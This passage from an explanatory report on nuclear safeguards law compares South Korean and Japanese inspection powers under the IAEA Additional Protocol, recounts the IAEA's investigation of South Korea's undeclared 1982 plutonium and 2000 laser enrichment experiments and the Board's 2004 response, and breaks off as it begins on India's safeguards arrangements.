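Hyung explains that entry needs a statute because Article 37 of the constitution allows the state to restrict people's rights only by statute, and only where national security, public order or public welfare makes it necessary. A compulsory inspection restricts the occupier's rights, so officials need a specific legal basis for it. The constitution also gives treaties the same effect as domestic law, but the Additional Protocol puts its duties on the government, so inspectors must rely on Article 98(4) for authority over a private occupier. Courts would probably be reluctant to read that article more broadly than its wording.

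### Comparison with Japan

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | People designated by the IAEA; for routine inspections, also those designated by a supplier government | People designated by the IAEA or by a supplier government |
| Escort | An official of the nuclear regulator; for routine inspections, an inspector from the designated body may attend instead | Officials of the Commission, who supervise the visit |
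| Scope | Premises of users of controlled material; for complementary access, also any other place the IAEA designates | Premises of people who deal with controlled material or do related research |
| Penalty for refusal | Fine of up to one million yen | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million won (about 7,000 US dollars), or both |

The difference in scope matters most. Suppose Hoshi Carbon, the fictional graphite maker, moved its factory to South Korea. It would still have no uranium, plutonium or thorium and do no research. The inspectors' power to enter would depend on the definition of "internationally controlled materials", which Article 2 leaves to an ordinance of the Prime Minister. If the ordinance covers Hoshi's nuclear-grade graphite, the inspectors may enter. Otherwise Article 98(4) gives them no power to enter, even though the Protocol requires South Korea to declare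 the factory.

The Commission's own officials have slightly wider access. Article 98(1) allows the Commission to demand reports from businesses that help build or run a reactor, and Article 98(2) allows officials to enter and check what those businesses reported. If Hoshi supplied a South Korean reactor project, officials might be able to visit its factory without the IAEA. They could tell the IAEA what they found, but the IAEA would be relying on the government's account of a place it wanted to inspect itself.

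The same difficulty arises when the IAEA asks to visit an ordinary warehouse or machine shop because of a tip. South Korea, like Norland, could claim to be "unable" to provide access. It could not easily claim this for a decommissioned nuclear facility, where the Protocol's duty to provide access is unqualified. However, a former operator that has given up all its nuclear material might fall outside Article 98(4).

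The escort rule could also cause trouble. Read literally, "supervision" suggests that the official directs the inspector, whereas Japan only requires an official to be present. The clause's reference to international commitments should prevent that reading, because the safeguards agreement bars escorts from delaying or impeding the IAEA's work. Staffing is a larger problem. Article 98(4) requires the escorts to be the Commission's own officials, whereas Japan can send staff from its designated body to accompany routine inspections. South Korea has 26 operating power reactors, and paragraph 80 of the IAEA's model agreement allows up to 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year for each. The maximum is therefore 1,300 inspector-days a year for the reactors alone, although the IAEA need not use them all. The escort requirement matters only when an occupier objects, since inspectors don't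 need a power of entry at a plant whose operator lets them in.

### The penalty for refusal

Article 117 of the Act, as Hyung quotes it, punishes anyone who refuses, obstructs or evades an inspection under Article 98(2) or 98(4), or who makes a false statement. The maximum fine is close to Japan's, but the South Korean penalty is heavier because it can include prison. The risk of prison also gives individual managers a personal reason to admit inspectors, even if the company would be willing to pay the fine. Article 120, headed "Joint Penalty Provisions", probably makes the company liable as well.

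A prison sentence for breaking the *Nuclear Safety Act* (2011) can also keep a company from getting a reactor construction permit. Under Article 14, in a translation of the text as amended to 2015, neither the person sentenced nor a company with that person among its executives can receive a permit until two years after the sentence ends. Japan has a comparable two-year bar on using controlled material, and a fine is enough to trigger it.

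South Korea still punishes obstruction of its own security inspections more severely. Under the separate law on physical protection and radiation disasters, a person who refuses certain inspections faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

In a paper on penalties related to nuclear inspections, Hyung (2020) asks whether the state should punish false statements in administrative inspections at all, given that the constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. For example, an honest answer from a laboratory head who had worked with undeclared uranium could be evidence of a crime. Hyung's question doesn't affect the offence of refusing entry.

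### Accounting for material and reporting research

The Act also requires people to keep the records that inspectors check. Under Article 15, a company with a permit to build a power reactor must write rules for accounting for nuclear material, which the translation calls "metrical control". The Commission must approve the rules before the company uses the material, and it can order improvements. According to the cross-references in KLRI's *Nuclear Safety Act* (2017), another official translation, the same duty applies to reactor operators, research reactors, fuel-cycle businesses, users of nuclear material and waste facilities.

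In practice, an operator divides its site into areas, measures the nuclear material in each and records every change over a set period (Kim Ki-hyun, *핵물질 계량관리 규제정책 동향*, 2016). The Commission inspects these accounts.

Article 98(1) covers research without nuclear material. Under it, the Commission may order anyone "engaged in the relevant research" to report on the work or submit documents, as the Enforcement Decree prescribes. The duty to report therefore arises from an order or from the Decree, whereas a Japanese company that starts making Annex I goods must notify the regulator under the statute itself. South Korea's statute does name researchers, whom Japan's notification duty does not cover.

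South Korea prepared for the Additional Protocol by amending its Atomic Energy Act and the Act's decree in 2001 (Min and Kim, 2003, *Comparison of the Additional Protocol with the Atomic Energy Act*), nearly three years before the Protocol took effect. The Nuclear Safety Act replaced the regulatory parts of the Atomic Energy Act in 2011.

A reporting duty works only if researchers recognise that it applies to them, and a chemist who has never handled uranium may not think of her work as nuclear. *A Study on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Obligations of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Research* (Yang, Lee and Shin, 2018) looked at government-funded projects and noted that researchers have difficulty meeting the international obligations. Article 106(3) requires nuclear businesses and researchers specified in the Decree to take training in non-proliferation controls.

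### The Commission and KINAC

The Commission holds the legal authority over safeguards, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) does much of the technical work. The Act establishes KINAC as a separate legal body. The Commission approves its directors, and the government may pay its costs. Its duties include safeguards work that the Commission entrusts to it, controls on nuclear imports and exports, physical protection, research and training.

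The Commission can entrust KINAC with inspecting operators' nuclear material accounts. Entry over an occupier's objection is different. The Enforcement Decree lists inspections and sampling under Article 98(2) and 98(4) among the work that the Commission may entrust to others, but the annex that divides up the work limits the task to providing staff and technical support. (Hyung's slides print these items under the heading of the nuclear safety institute, KINS, but they sit beside the accounting inspections and plainly describe KINAC's work.)

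Operators must undergo the accounting inspection and face punishment if it does not take place, but in Hyung's view it gives KINAC no power to enter, question people or take samples. Those powers come from Article 98, and he argues that entrusted bodies must not carry out inspections under it. If he is right, a KINAC specialist can help at a disputed visit, but the visit needs a Commission official with authority under the Act. Japan avoids this problem for its national inspections because its statute gives its designated body's staff a power of entry.

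### A request to visit a university laboratory

Suppose a chemistry group at the fictional Hanbit University develops a way to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The government funds the project, and the group uses non-radioactive substitutes for the fuel. South Korea must declare the work to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol because it is government-funded fuel-cycle research. The Commission obtains the details from the university, using Article 98(1) if it needs to, and KINAC can advise the group on what to include.

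A year later the IAEA finds a published paper describing equipment missing from the declaration. The government's explanation does not settle the matter, so the IAEA asks for complementary access on 24 hours' notice. The Commission has to designate an official to supervise the visit, because Article 98(4) does not authorise the inspectors to enter without one. The Commission can also ask KINAC to send specialists who understand the chemistry.

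The Commission or KINAC then has to contact the university. Article 98 sets no minimum notice for the occupier, but a general statute on administrative investigations, which Hyung compares with the nuclear rules, requires agencies to send the occupier a document before an on-site investigation. If that requirement applies to IAEA visits, the Commission has to prepare and deliver the document within the same 24 hours. The professor in charge might be abroad, so the university needs someone else who can unlock the laboratory and find the records.

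The group is preparing a patent application and doesn't want visitors to photograph its apparatus. Like Hoshi in Japan, it has to ask the government to request managed access. The inspectors might then take wipe samples from the benches while part of the equipment stays covered.

The Commission official and the IAEA inspectors show their certificates, and the inspectors look at the equipment and take samples. They also want to ask a doctoral student why the declaration left out the new equipment. Article 98(4) allows them to question people only within the scope of international commitments, which do not include interviews during complementary access, so the student could argue that she need not answer the IAEA. If the visit also serves to check what the university reported, the Commission official can ask her the same question under Article 98(2), and a false answer would be an offence.

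If the university refuses entry, the person responsible risks prosecution, but Article 98 does not authorise the inspectors to break in. If the official's own inspection shows that the declaration was incomplete, the Commission can order the university to correct it. Article 98(3) gives the Commission this power for breaches of international commitments as well as of the Act.

A private company doing the same research with its own money would be in much the same position. The Protocol requires the government only to make "every reasonable effort" to report such work, but Article 98 does not distinguish between public and private research. South Korea's domestic power therefore goes beyond the treaty's requirements for laboratories, although it falls short of them for manufacturers.

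### Enrichment and nuclear-powered submarines

South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for weapons. Its 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States prohibits enrichment and reprocessing in principle without American consent, according to Shim Sang-min's 2025 brief for the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, *한미 간 상호보완적 원자력 협정 개정 방안*.

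The American position changed after Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung met in Gyeongju in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to the ROK's civil uranium enrichment" and reprocessing, consistent with the existing agreement and subject to American law. The fact sheet also opened the way for South Korea to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which Seoul wants in response to North Korea's nuclear weapons.

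South Korea would not need a new power of entry for an enrichment plant, because the operator would handle controlled material and Article 98(4) would apply. The accounting rules would apply too. Inspectors would have more work, however, and a reprocessing plant could add far more, as Japan's experience suggests.

South Korea could use the exemption for non-explosive military uses to take submarine fuel out of safeguards. Jang (2022), in *A Study on Domestic and Foreign Regulations and Treaty*, a shipbuilder's study of nuclear-powered vessels, concluded that South Korea would probably need to submit a proposal to the IAEA for consultation. Jang also found that the Nuclear Safety Act had no rules for such vessels, and that agreements with supplier countries prohibited military use of the fuel they provide.

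Article 98(4) includes the word "ship", but it would not necessarily let inspectors aboard a submarine, because the clause applies to material under international control and only within the scope of South Korea's commitments. Once the submarine's fuel left safeguards under an agreed arrangement, inspectors' access would depend on the terms of that arrangement. They would still have to establish that the fuel went into the submarine and came back out, and that no one used the exemption to hide material for weapons.

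In a later Asan brief, *우리나라 원자력 이용에 대한 제언*, Shim (2025) warned that discussions within the government about South Korea producing its own submarine fuel after the American agreement ends could cast doubt on the country's commitments to non-proliferation and even to peaceful use. The United States could respond under several sanctions laws, including the Atomic Energy Act, which would allow it to stop nuclear cooperation and demand the return of American fuel. Shim thinks this would effectively shut down South Korea's reactors.

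### The proposed Basic Law

In *Why South Korea Needs a Basic Law* (2026), Jun Bong-geun, an emeritus professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, proposes a Basic Law on the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy. It would make peaceful use, non-proliferation and nuclear transparency the highest principles of South Korea's nuclear legislation, and would prohibit diverting civilian enrichment plants to supply submarines. The government has already said that enrichment would be for civilian purposes only and that the United States would supply low-enriched fuel for the submarines. The Basic Law would make that policy legally binding.

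Jun mainly argues that a statute is a stronger commitment than a promise by a president or minister, because it creates legal duties and people who break them can face sanctions. He thinks South Korea needs this extra assurance because North Korea's arsenal is growing and many South Koreans support having their own nuclear weapons. President Lee called that option "realistically impossible" in December 2025, but a later president might disagree. Jun also argues that foreign governments are more likely to accept enrichment in South Korea if it is under legal oversight. He points to Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act as a model.

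A Basic Law is arguably unnecessary. Jun acknowledges the objection that South Korea already carries out its obligations under the NPT and other agreements, many of which the law would repeat. A future parliament that wanted nuclear weapons could also repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, which would give other governments some warning. The ban on using civilian plants for submarines would meet more practical opposition, since it would close off the domestic fuel supply that some officials have discussed. Supporters of a domestic supply could argue that South Korea should not depend on American fuel for its navy. Jun would presumably answer that keeping the option open makes it harder to get enrichment at all.

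Jun's proposal would change little for inspectors directly. It includes no new power of entry or wider duty to report, so the IAEA would still have no right to enter a factory that falls outside Article 98(4). The proposed law might help indirectly, by weakening a possible objection to the Commission's demands for reports. Article 98(1) allows the Commission to demand reports only when it considers them necessary to enforce the Nuclear Safety Act, whose stated purpose is to prevent radiation disasters and protect public safety. A researcher who uses no radioactive material could argue that such a demand has nothing to do with safety. Japan's Act avoids this argument because its purposes include carrying out treaties. A South Korean statute that made non-proliferation a principle of all nuclear law would weaken the argument there.

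Parliament could widen inspectors' access by amending Article 98(4) to cover manufacturers of declared equipment and any other place the IAEA designates under the Protocol. Businesses with no connection to nuclear energy might object to giving foreign officials a right to enter their premises. The Protocol's limits on the grounds for entry, the methods inspectors can use and their access to secrets would partly address this objection, and South Korea has already accepted the corresponding duty as a state.

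## What did South Korea's 2004 disclosure show about the limits of inspection rights?

South Korea took on the wider duty to admit inspectors in February 2004, when its Additional Protocol came into force. Six months later it told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting it. By November the IAEA had listed unreported experiments going back to 1979, including plutonium separation. South Korea should have declared all of them, because it had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1975.

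The scientists worked at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the government's nuclear research body. Secret work there was especially alarming because South Korea had started a nuclear weapons programme in 1974, which it ended in late 1976 under American pressure, according to Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. In 1978 the CIA noted that South Korea was buying lasers, which suggested limited work on separating isotopes, but the CIA had no evidence of experiments with uranium.

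### Plutonium particles in Seoul

The first evidence came from TRIGA Mark III, a research reactor at KAERI's site in Seoul. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells. Depleted uranium, which contains less of the isotope U-235 than natural uranium, partly turns into plutonium inside a reactor. Chemists can extract the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. South Korea had declared nothing that would explain the particles.

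The follow-up was slow, according to the IAEA's report to its Board in November 2004. Routine sampling in hot cells was still new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution and did not begin consultations until December 1999, and South Korea admitted nothing at that stage. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and that December the IAEA asked for an explanation. South Korea acknowledged the experiment in a letter on 31 March 2004, more than six years after the first result.

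KAERI had put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in the reactor for 82 days in the second half of 1981. In April and May 1982 its chemists dissolved the fuel and tried to extract the plutonium with a process based on PUREX, the solvent method used in commercial reprocessing. South Korea estimated that the resulting solution contained less than 40 mg of plutonium. According to the IAEA's report, about 0.7 g had been produced in the fuel, though some accounts, including the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, give that as the amount separated.

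South Korea's reports to the IAEA had contained a clue since the early 1980s. South Korea first reported that the assembly went into the reactor for irradiation. Its inventory of 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly in the reactor core, although the chemists had dissolved it that spring. In September 1983 it reported discarding an *unirradiated* assembly, which contradicted its first report. The IAEA's account mentions no query about the contradiction before the 1997 samples, and by 1983 inspectors had no assembly left to measure.

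Inspectors could take samples at the reactor because it was already a safeguarded facility. Article 74 of South Korea's safeguards agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975*, 1976) allows "other objective methods" of proven technical feasibility, and Article 75 provides for additional samples by arrangement with the government. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) claims that KAERI permitted the sampling without being obliged to. The agreement's wording partly supports this claim, since it leaves the arrangements to be agreed. But a state that refused every arrangement would have struggled to show that it was taking the "necessary steps" to let inspectors work effectively, as Article 9 requires.

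The agreement gave the IAEA less help in getting an explanation. Article 20 requires South Korea to consult when the IAEA asks, and South Korea did. To go further, the IAEA would have had to request a special inspection or take the dispute to the Board, and its report records neither step.

### The refusals at the laser centre

The uranium enrichment took place at another KAERI site, in Daejeon, where a laser centre worked on atomic vapour laser isotope separation (AVLIS). In this method, scientists vaporise a metal and tune lasers to a frequency that only one isotope absorbs. The light gives those atoms an electric charge, so a charged plate can collect them. KAERI was using the method on gadolinium, which has an isotope that absorbs neutrons well and is useful in reactors, and on other non-nuclear metals. A laboratory that can separate isotopes of those metals can use much the same equipment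 on uranium, with the lasers set to a different frequency.

KAERI's interest in uranium was partly public. In *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a survey of the open literature, Gorwitz (2004) found that KAERI researchers had been publishing since the early 1990s on the spectroscopy of uranium vapour, which measures the frequencies that uranium atoms absorb. These papers did not show that anyone had enriched uranium, but they gave the IAEA a reason to look at the centre.

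The IAEA asked to visit on 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003, to confirm what kind of work the centre did. Both requests were for a voluntary "transparency measure", and South Korea refused them. The IAEA and the state choose the strategic points for routine inspections from information the state provides. South Korea had reported no nuclear material at the centre, so inspectors had no strategic points to visit there.

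If South Korea had declared the uranium experiments and the facilities where they took place, as the agreement required, the IAEA would have had the right to inspect them. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr in September 2004 that Seoul did not have to allow the visits because it had not yet ratified the protocol. That is a reasonable defence of the refusals, but it does not excuse the failure to report the uranium.

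The IAEA could have requested a special inspection. Its Director General had stated in 1992 that it had the authority to do so even at undeclared sites, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) by Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the South Korean case came to the Board. But the IAEA's firmest evidence at that point that South Korea's information was inadequate was two particles from a different site, and South Korea could have disputed the request.

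A stronger power of entry in South Korean law would not have helped the inspectors, because the laser centre belonged to a government institute and the government itself turned the IAEA away. The inspectors needed the state's consent, and South Korea had signed the Additional Protocol but not yet brought it into force.

### From the protocol to the declaration

The protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. When IAEA inspectors visited the laser centre in March, South Korea argued that environmental sampling could begin only after it had submitted its declaration under Article 2.a of the protocol. It continued to insist that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material.

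South Korea's argument about sampling had some basis in the protocol. A state has 180 days after entry into force to make its first declaration, and until then the IAEA can't cite a question about the declaration as grounds for visiting a location outside a nuclear site. The IAEA could have answered that the laser centre was part of KAERI's nuclear site, where it doesn't need such a question. The IAEA didn't say in its report whether it accepted South Korea's reading. At most, the argument could delay sampling until the declaration was due in August.

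KAERI told the science ministry about the enrichment in late June. Kang and colleagues think it did so because environmental samples would probably have exposed the work. They say the ministry reported the enrichment to the IAEA on 17 August, exactly 180 days after the protocol took effect, whereas the IAEA gives the date as 23 August.

South Korea declared that KAERI had run three enrichment experiments in January and February 2000. The scientists used 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal as feed and produced 200 mg of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2% U-235 and the highest was 77%, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium. South Korea said that KAERI had since dismantled the equipment, and the government offered the equipment and the material for inspection.

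An IAEA team arrived on 30 August, and two more missions followed in September and November. To try to trace the uranium metal to its source, the inspectors visited a chemical plant in Ulsan, a research institute in Seoul and a former coal mine at Goesan. They also visited the manufacturers of laser components, examined records, interviewed scientists and put seals on the dismantled equipment. The interviews depended on South Korea's cooperation, since the protocol gave the inspectors no right to them.

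| Activity | What South Korea declared | What the IAEA established |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | On 23 August 2004: three experiments, 3.5 kg of feed, 200 mg of product, average enrichment 10.2%, maximum 77% | First samples of the product averaged about 10%; calculations were consistent with the declared levels; experiments also took place in May 2000, and there were at least ten related experiments from 1993 to 2000 |
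| Production of natural uranium metal, 1980s | During the inspections: about 154 kg. The August declaration left out some of the conversion work | 133 kg remained; the IAEA could not confirm the total because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994 |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | On 31 March 2004: one experiment. On 5 November: 0.7 g of plutonium produced in the fuel | Particles in samples reported in 1997 and 2003; the experiment took place no later than 1982; the plutonium was about 98% Pu-239, the isotope that weapon designers want |
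| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | On 21 October 2004, in reply to an IAEA question: 700 g of natural uranium oxide used, a very small amount enriched to 0.72% | The question came from open sources; the IAEA took swipe samples in November 2004 and was still assessing the declaration |

South Korea stated that certain uranium came from ore dug at Goesan, but the IAEA's samples contained depleted uranium, which does not occur in natural ore. South Korea supplied further information on 8 November, three days before the Director General issued his report. The Director General also asked for operating records of the plutonium experiment, but South Korean officials maintained that none survived.

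### How much material was involved?

The IAEA measures the seriousness of a diversion in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

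| Material | Amount in South Korea | Significant quantity | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium at the 10.2% average | 200 mg × 0.102 = 20.4 mg of U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| The same uranium if all of it had reached 77% | 200 mg × 0.77 = 154 mg of U-235 | 25 kg of U-235 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Plutonium produced in the fuel | 0.7 g | 8 kg | 1 in 11,400 |
| Plutonium in the solution, at South Korea's upper estimate | 40 mg | 8 kg | 1 in 200,000 |
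| Natural uranium metal | 154 kg × 0.0071 = 1.1 kg of U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 1 in 70 |

The second row deliberately overstates the uranium. Even on that assumption, KAERI would have had to repeat its entire run of experiments about 160,000 times to accumulate one significant quantity. Kang and colleagues also argue that production for weapons would have needed far larger machines than KAERI had.

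But the small quantities don't show how much the scientists learned. Gorwitz argued that once a laboratory has mastered the physics, scaling up is mostly engineering, which South Korea could manage. The experiments showed that KAERI could enrich natural uranium to 77% with lasers, though only in tiny amounts. That is why the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the activities a matter of serious concern while accepting that the amounts were not significant.

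### What did the government know?

South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had done all this "without the knowledge or authorization of the Government". It said that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser work and that some 14 KAERI scientists took part. The president, Chang In-soon, had "personally authorized the experiment", according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004). He denied any ambition beyond science. He told the *Washington Post* on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average, although his government had already given the IAEA the figure of 77%.

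A diplomat in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known about the experiments, citing the number of government scientists involved, the cost of the equipment and earlier efforts to deceive the IAEA. This evidence is not conclusive. Fourteen scientists could have kept the experiments secret from the ministry, and KAERI already had expensive lasers for its legitimate work on other metals. The government did assure the IAEA in 2004 that the programme used no nuclear material, but it may have been repeating what KAERI had told it.

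The claim is harder to accept for the plutonium work. The government had first reported to the IAEA that the assembly was irradiated, then sent a report describing it as unirradiated. In September 2004 the science ministry reportedly said that the government had told the IAEA of the experiments in 1983, in a report that contained an error. If so, someone in the government knew about them. But Kang and colleagues believe that the ministry did not learn of the plutonium separation until 2003. In its report, the IAEA repeated the government's claim without endorsing it and said it would investigate the laser work further.

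The government was responsible for the missing reports whatever it knew, because the safeguards agreement puts the reporting duty on the state. If officials did not know, the state's system of accounting for nuclear material had failed for about twenty years.

### A control body outside KAERI

One weakness in the system was that KAERI, the institute with the most sensitive research, also housed the people who helped to check it. They worked for the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, a KAERI affiliate that supported the ministry on safeguards. In October 2004 the government replaced the centre with the National Nuclear Management and Control Agency. It deliberately separated the new agency from KAERI to remove doubts about its independence, according to Cheon's *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study from the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification.

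The separation also mattered to the IAEA because, under Article 81 of the safeguards agreement, it may consider how far facility operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system when deciding how intensively to inspect.

The new agency reviewed accounting rules, carried out safeguards inspections, supported the IAEA's inspections and managed information for the Additional Protocol. It also had to develop compulsory training in nuclear controls for scientists and other workers. KINAC does similar work today. In September the government had announced four principles on peaceful nuclear energy, which renounced nuclear weapons and promised transparency and full cooperation with IAEA inspections. These repeated commitments South Korea had made since 1991. The new agency was the more practical reform, since it let the government learn about KAERI's work from people who did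 not answer to KAERI's president. The agency did not expand the IAEA's right of access, which came from the protocol.

### The Board's decision

The IAEA's Board of Governors considered the case on 26 November 2004. According to the chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), the Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" about the failure to report, and noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The Board welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective actions, and added that events there showed the usefulness of the Additional Protocol.

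The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes their reports to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can avoid this duty by not making the finding. It adopted no resolution on South Korea, so the Security Council received no report.

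South Korea had lobbied hard for this result, according to *U.N. Nuclear Agency Rebukes South Korea* (2004), a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times. Goldschmidt, who thinks the Board was wrong, lists several reasons for its decision. South Korea had disclosed the laser experiments itself, cooperated afterwards and maintained that the government had not known about them. It was also taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so a referral would have been embarrassing.

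The IAEA continued to investigate for more than three years. In June 2008 it reached the same "broader conclusion" about South Korea for 2007 that it had reached about Japan for every year since 2003. Na (2008), in *IAEA Confirms Korea Uses Atomic Energy Peacefully*, reported that the IAEA had confirmed the country "has not engaged in any questionable nuclear activities". That goes too far, because the IAEA had resolved its questions about the past experiments but had not withdrawn its finding that South Korea failed to report them.

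### Was there a double standard with Iran?

Iran also failed to report nuclear material and experiments over many years, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. In *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009), the American historian and journalist Gareth Porter argued that the two countries were treated differently for political reasons. He pointed out that both had secretly converted uranium, enriched it with lasers and worked with plutonium. Iran had used more natural uranium in its laser experiments, 8 kg compared with South Korea's 3.5 kg, but South Korea had reached 77% enrichment, while Iran had not at that time enriched uranium to any level that pointed to weapons. Porter also relayed a *Washington Post* report that South Korean officials had threatened ElBaradei's re-election to keep the enrichment out of his report.

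A partial reply is that the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either. When ElBaradei delivered a damning report on Iran in November 2003, the Board held back because Iran had agreed to sign an additional protocol and suspend enrichment. It found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work. So in November 2004 the Board was giving both governments credit for promises and cooperation. The lasting difference is that it never found South Korea in non-compliance.

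South Korea's defenders pointed to the small scale of its activities. Oh Joon, a Foreign Ministry official, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that this was an isolated case and that South Korea had no enrichment or reprocessing programme. The quantities do not distinguish South Korea from Iran as clearly as he suggested. By Goldschmidt's figures, Iran used about 30 kg of uranium metal in its undeclared experiments, about a fifth of what South Korea produced. Iran tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kg of uranium gas.

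Iran's conduct and purpose are better reasons for treating it differently from South Korea. Goldschmidt saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea and no reason to conclude that it had a systematic policy of concealment, but he thought a military purpose was plausible in Iran. South Korea also opened its laboratories and made its scientists available once it had admitted the work. Porter would answer that investigators never properly tested South Korea's innocent explanation. He quotes David Albright, an American proliferation expert, who thought that enrichment so close to bomb grade meant someone had wanted the ability to make weapons.

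Goldschmidt accepts that the cases differed, but he considers South Korea's failures a clear case of non-compliance. They involved sensitive work over many years, and some of South Korea's early actions looked like attempts to conceal it. He thinks the Board confused deciding whether a state broke its agreement with deciding what should happen to it. In March 2004 the Board had found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya faced no sanctions as a result. Goldschmidt proposed a similar resolution for South Korea, even years afterwards.

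The strongest criticism of the Board is that its leniency toward South Korea gave Iran an argument. Iran claimed that its own referral had no legal basis because the inspectors' reports had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replied that the report on Libya had not used the word either. A finding against South Korea would have made that reply easier, because the Board could have pointed to a friendly country it had judged by the same rule.

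Some South Koreans thought their country was held to a stricter standard than Japan. Kang Jungmin, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*) that many researchers resented needing American approval for enrichment and reprocessing experiments when Japan faced fewer restrictions. Cheon noted that Japan could not account for 206 kg of plutonium from its reprocessing work in 2003. That is nearly 26 significant quantities, and the South Korean fuel contained less than a thousandth of one. But Japan had promptly reported the discrepancy to the IAEA, while South Korea had reported its plutonium as something else. The Board's concern was undeclared work, which it could not assess until someone disclosed it.

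### Did the protocol bring the facts out?

The Additional Protocol, which the Board credited, explains some of the discoveries much better than others. Sampling under the old safeguards agreement exposed the plutonium experiment. By the time the protocol took effect, the IAEA had held the first particles for six years and had already asked South Korea to explain the second set. South Korea sent its letter about six weeks later, so the prospect of wider access may have hastened the admission, but the country already had to explain physical evidence.

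The protocol was probably decisive in exposing the laser enrichment. The IAEA had no samples from the laser centre and had twice failed to get in. KAERI disclosed the experiments to its ministry before any inspector had discovered them, as the deadline for the declaration approached and with sampling due to follow. The account of KAERI's motives comes from Kang and colleagues, who were writing within days of the news, but the timing supports them. The Seoul samples must have made the threat of detection more credible, since the IAEA had found traces of plutonium work 15 years after it took place.

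South Korea declared that it had used 3.5 kg of uranium metal, which led the inspectors to ask where the metal came from. Through ordinary enquiries, they found conversion work missing from the declaration. They learned of the chemical enrichment from open sources, and the IAEA could have followed up that information under either agreement.

The protocol could also have worked sooner if South Korea had brought it into force as quickly as Japan did, about a year after signing. South Korea signed in June 1999, and KAERI ran its enrichment experiments between January and May 2000, while the government was still preparing to bring the protocol into force. On Japan's schedule, the protocol would have taken effect in summer 2000, and South Korea's first declaration would have been due around the end of that year. Inspectors could then have asked for samples within months of the last experiment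 instead of four years later.

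## How does India open some nuclear facilities to inspectors and keep others closed?

Unlike South Korea, India has never promised to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. If an Indian laboratory secretly enriched uranium with lasers, as South Korea's KAERI did in 2000, India would not necessarily break any agreement with the agency. The IAEA would have no right to a report or a visit if the uranium came from an Indian mine and the laboratory was not on India's list of safeguarded facilities. India wants to keep this freedom because it makes nuclear weapons, but since 2009 it has also allowed inspections at most of its power reactors.

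### The bargain with the United States

India's list of facilities open to inspectors came out of a trade deal. The main exporters of nuclear technology, which belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, normally sold reactors and fuel only to states with comprehensive safeguards or to the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. India fit neither category. In *India and the Additional Protocol*, the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2009) wrote that India had been isolated from nuclear commerce for nearly two decades.

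In a joint statement with the United States on 18 July 2005, India said that it would separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities in phases, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and voluntarily place them under safeguards. In return, the United States promised to seek changes to its own law and to the suppliers' rules so that India could buy fuel and reactors.

India decided which facilities counted as civilian. A reactor that supplies electricity could be classed as civilian or military, since any reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in weapons. In 2006 India agreed to put 14 thermal power reactors (the ordinary kind) under IAEA monitoring and left another eight outside (Crail, 2009, *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol*). The IAEA's Board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group then exempted India from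 its usual rule.

When the IAEA Board approved India's new safeguards agreement in 2008, the agency already applied safeguards to six Indian reactors under agreements concluded between 1971 and 1994 (IAEA, 2008). Most of these agreements arose from particular purchases. IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) list one with Canada, two for heavy water and a power station from the Soviet Union, and one for nuclear material from France. India asked for the new agreement to be an "umbrella agreement", so that it could add any facility by letter without negotiating each time. Once a facility is on the new agreement's list, safeguards under an older agreement can be suspended if the other parties agree (paragraph 22 of the new agreement).

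### How a facility joins the list

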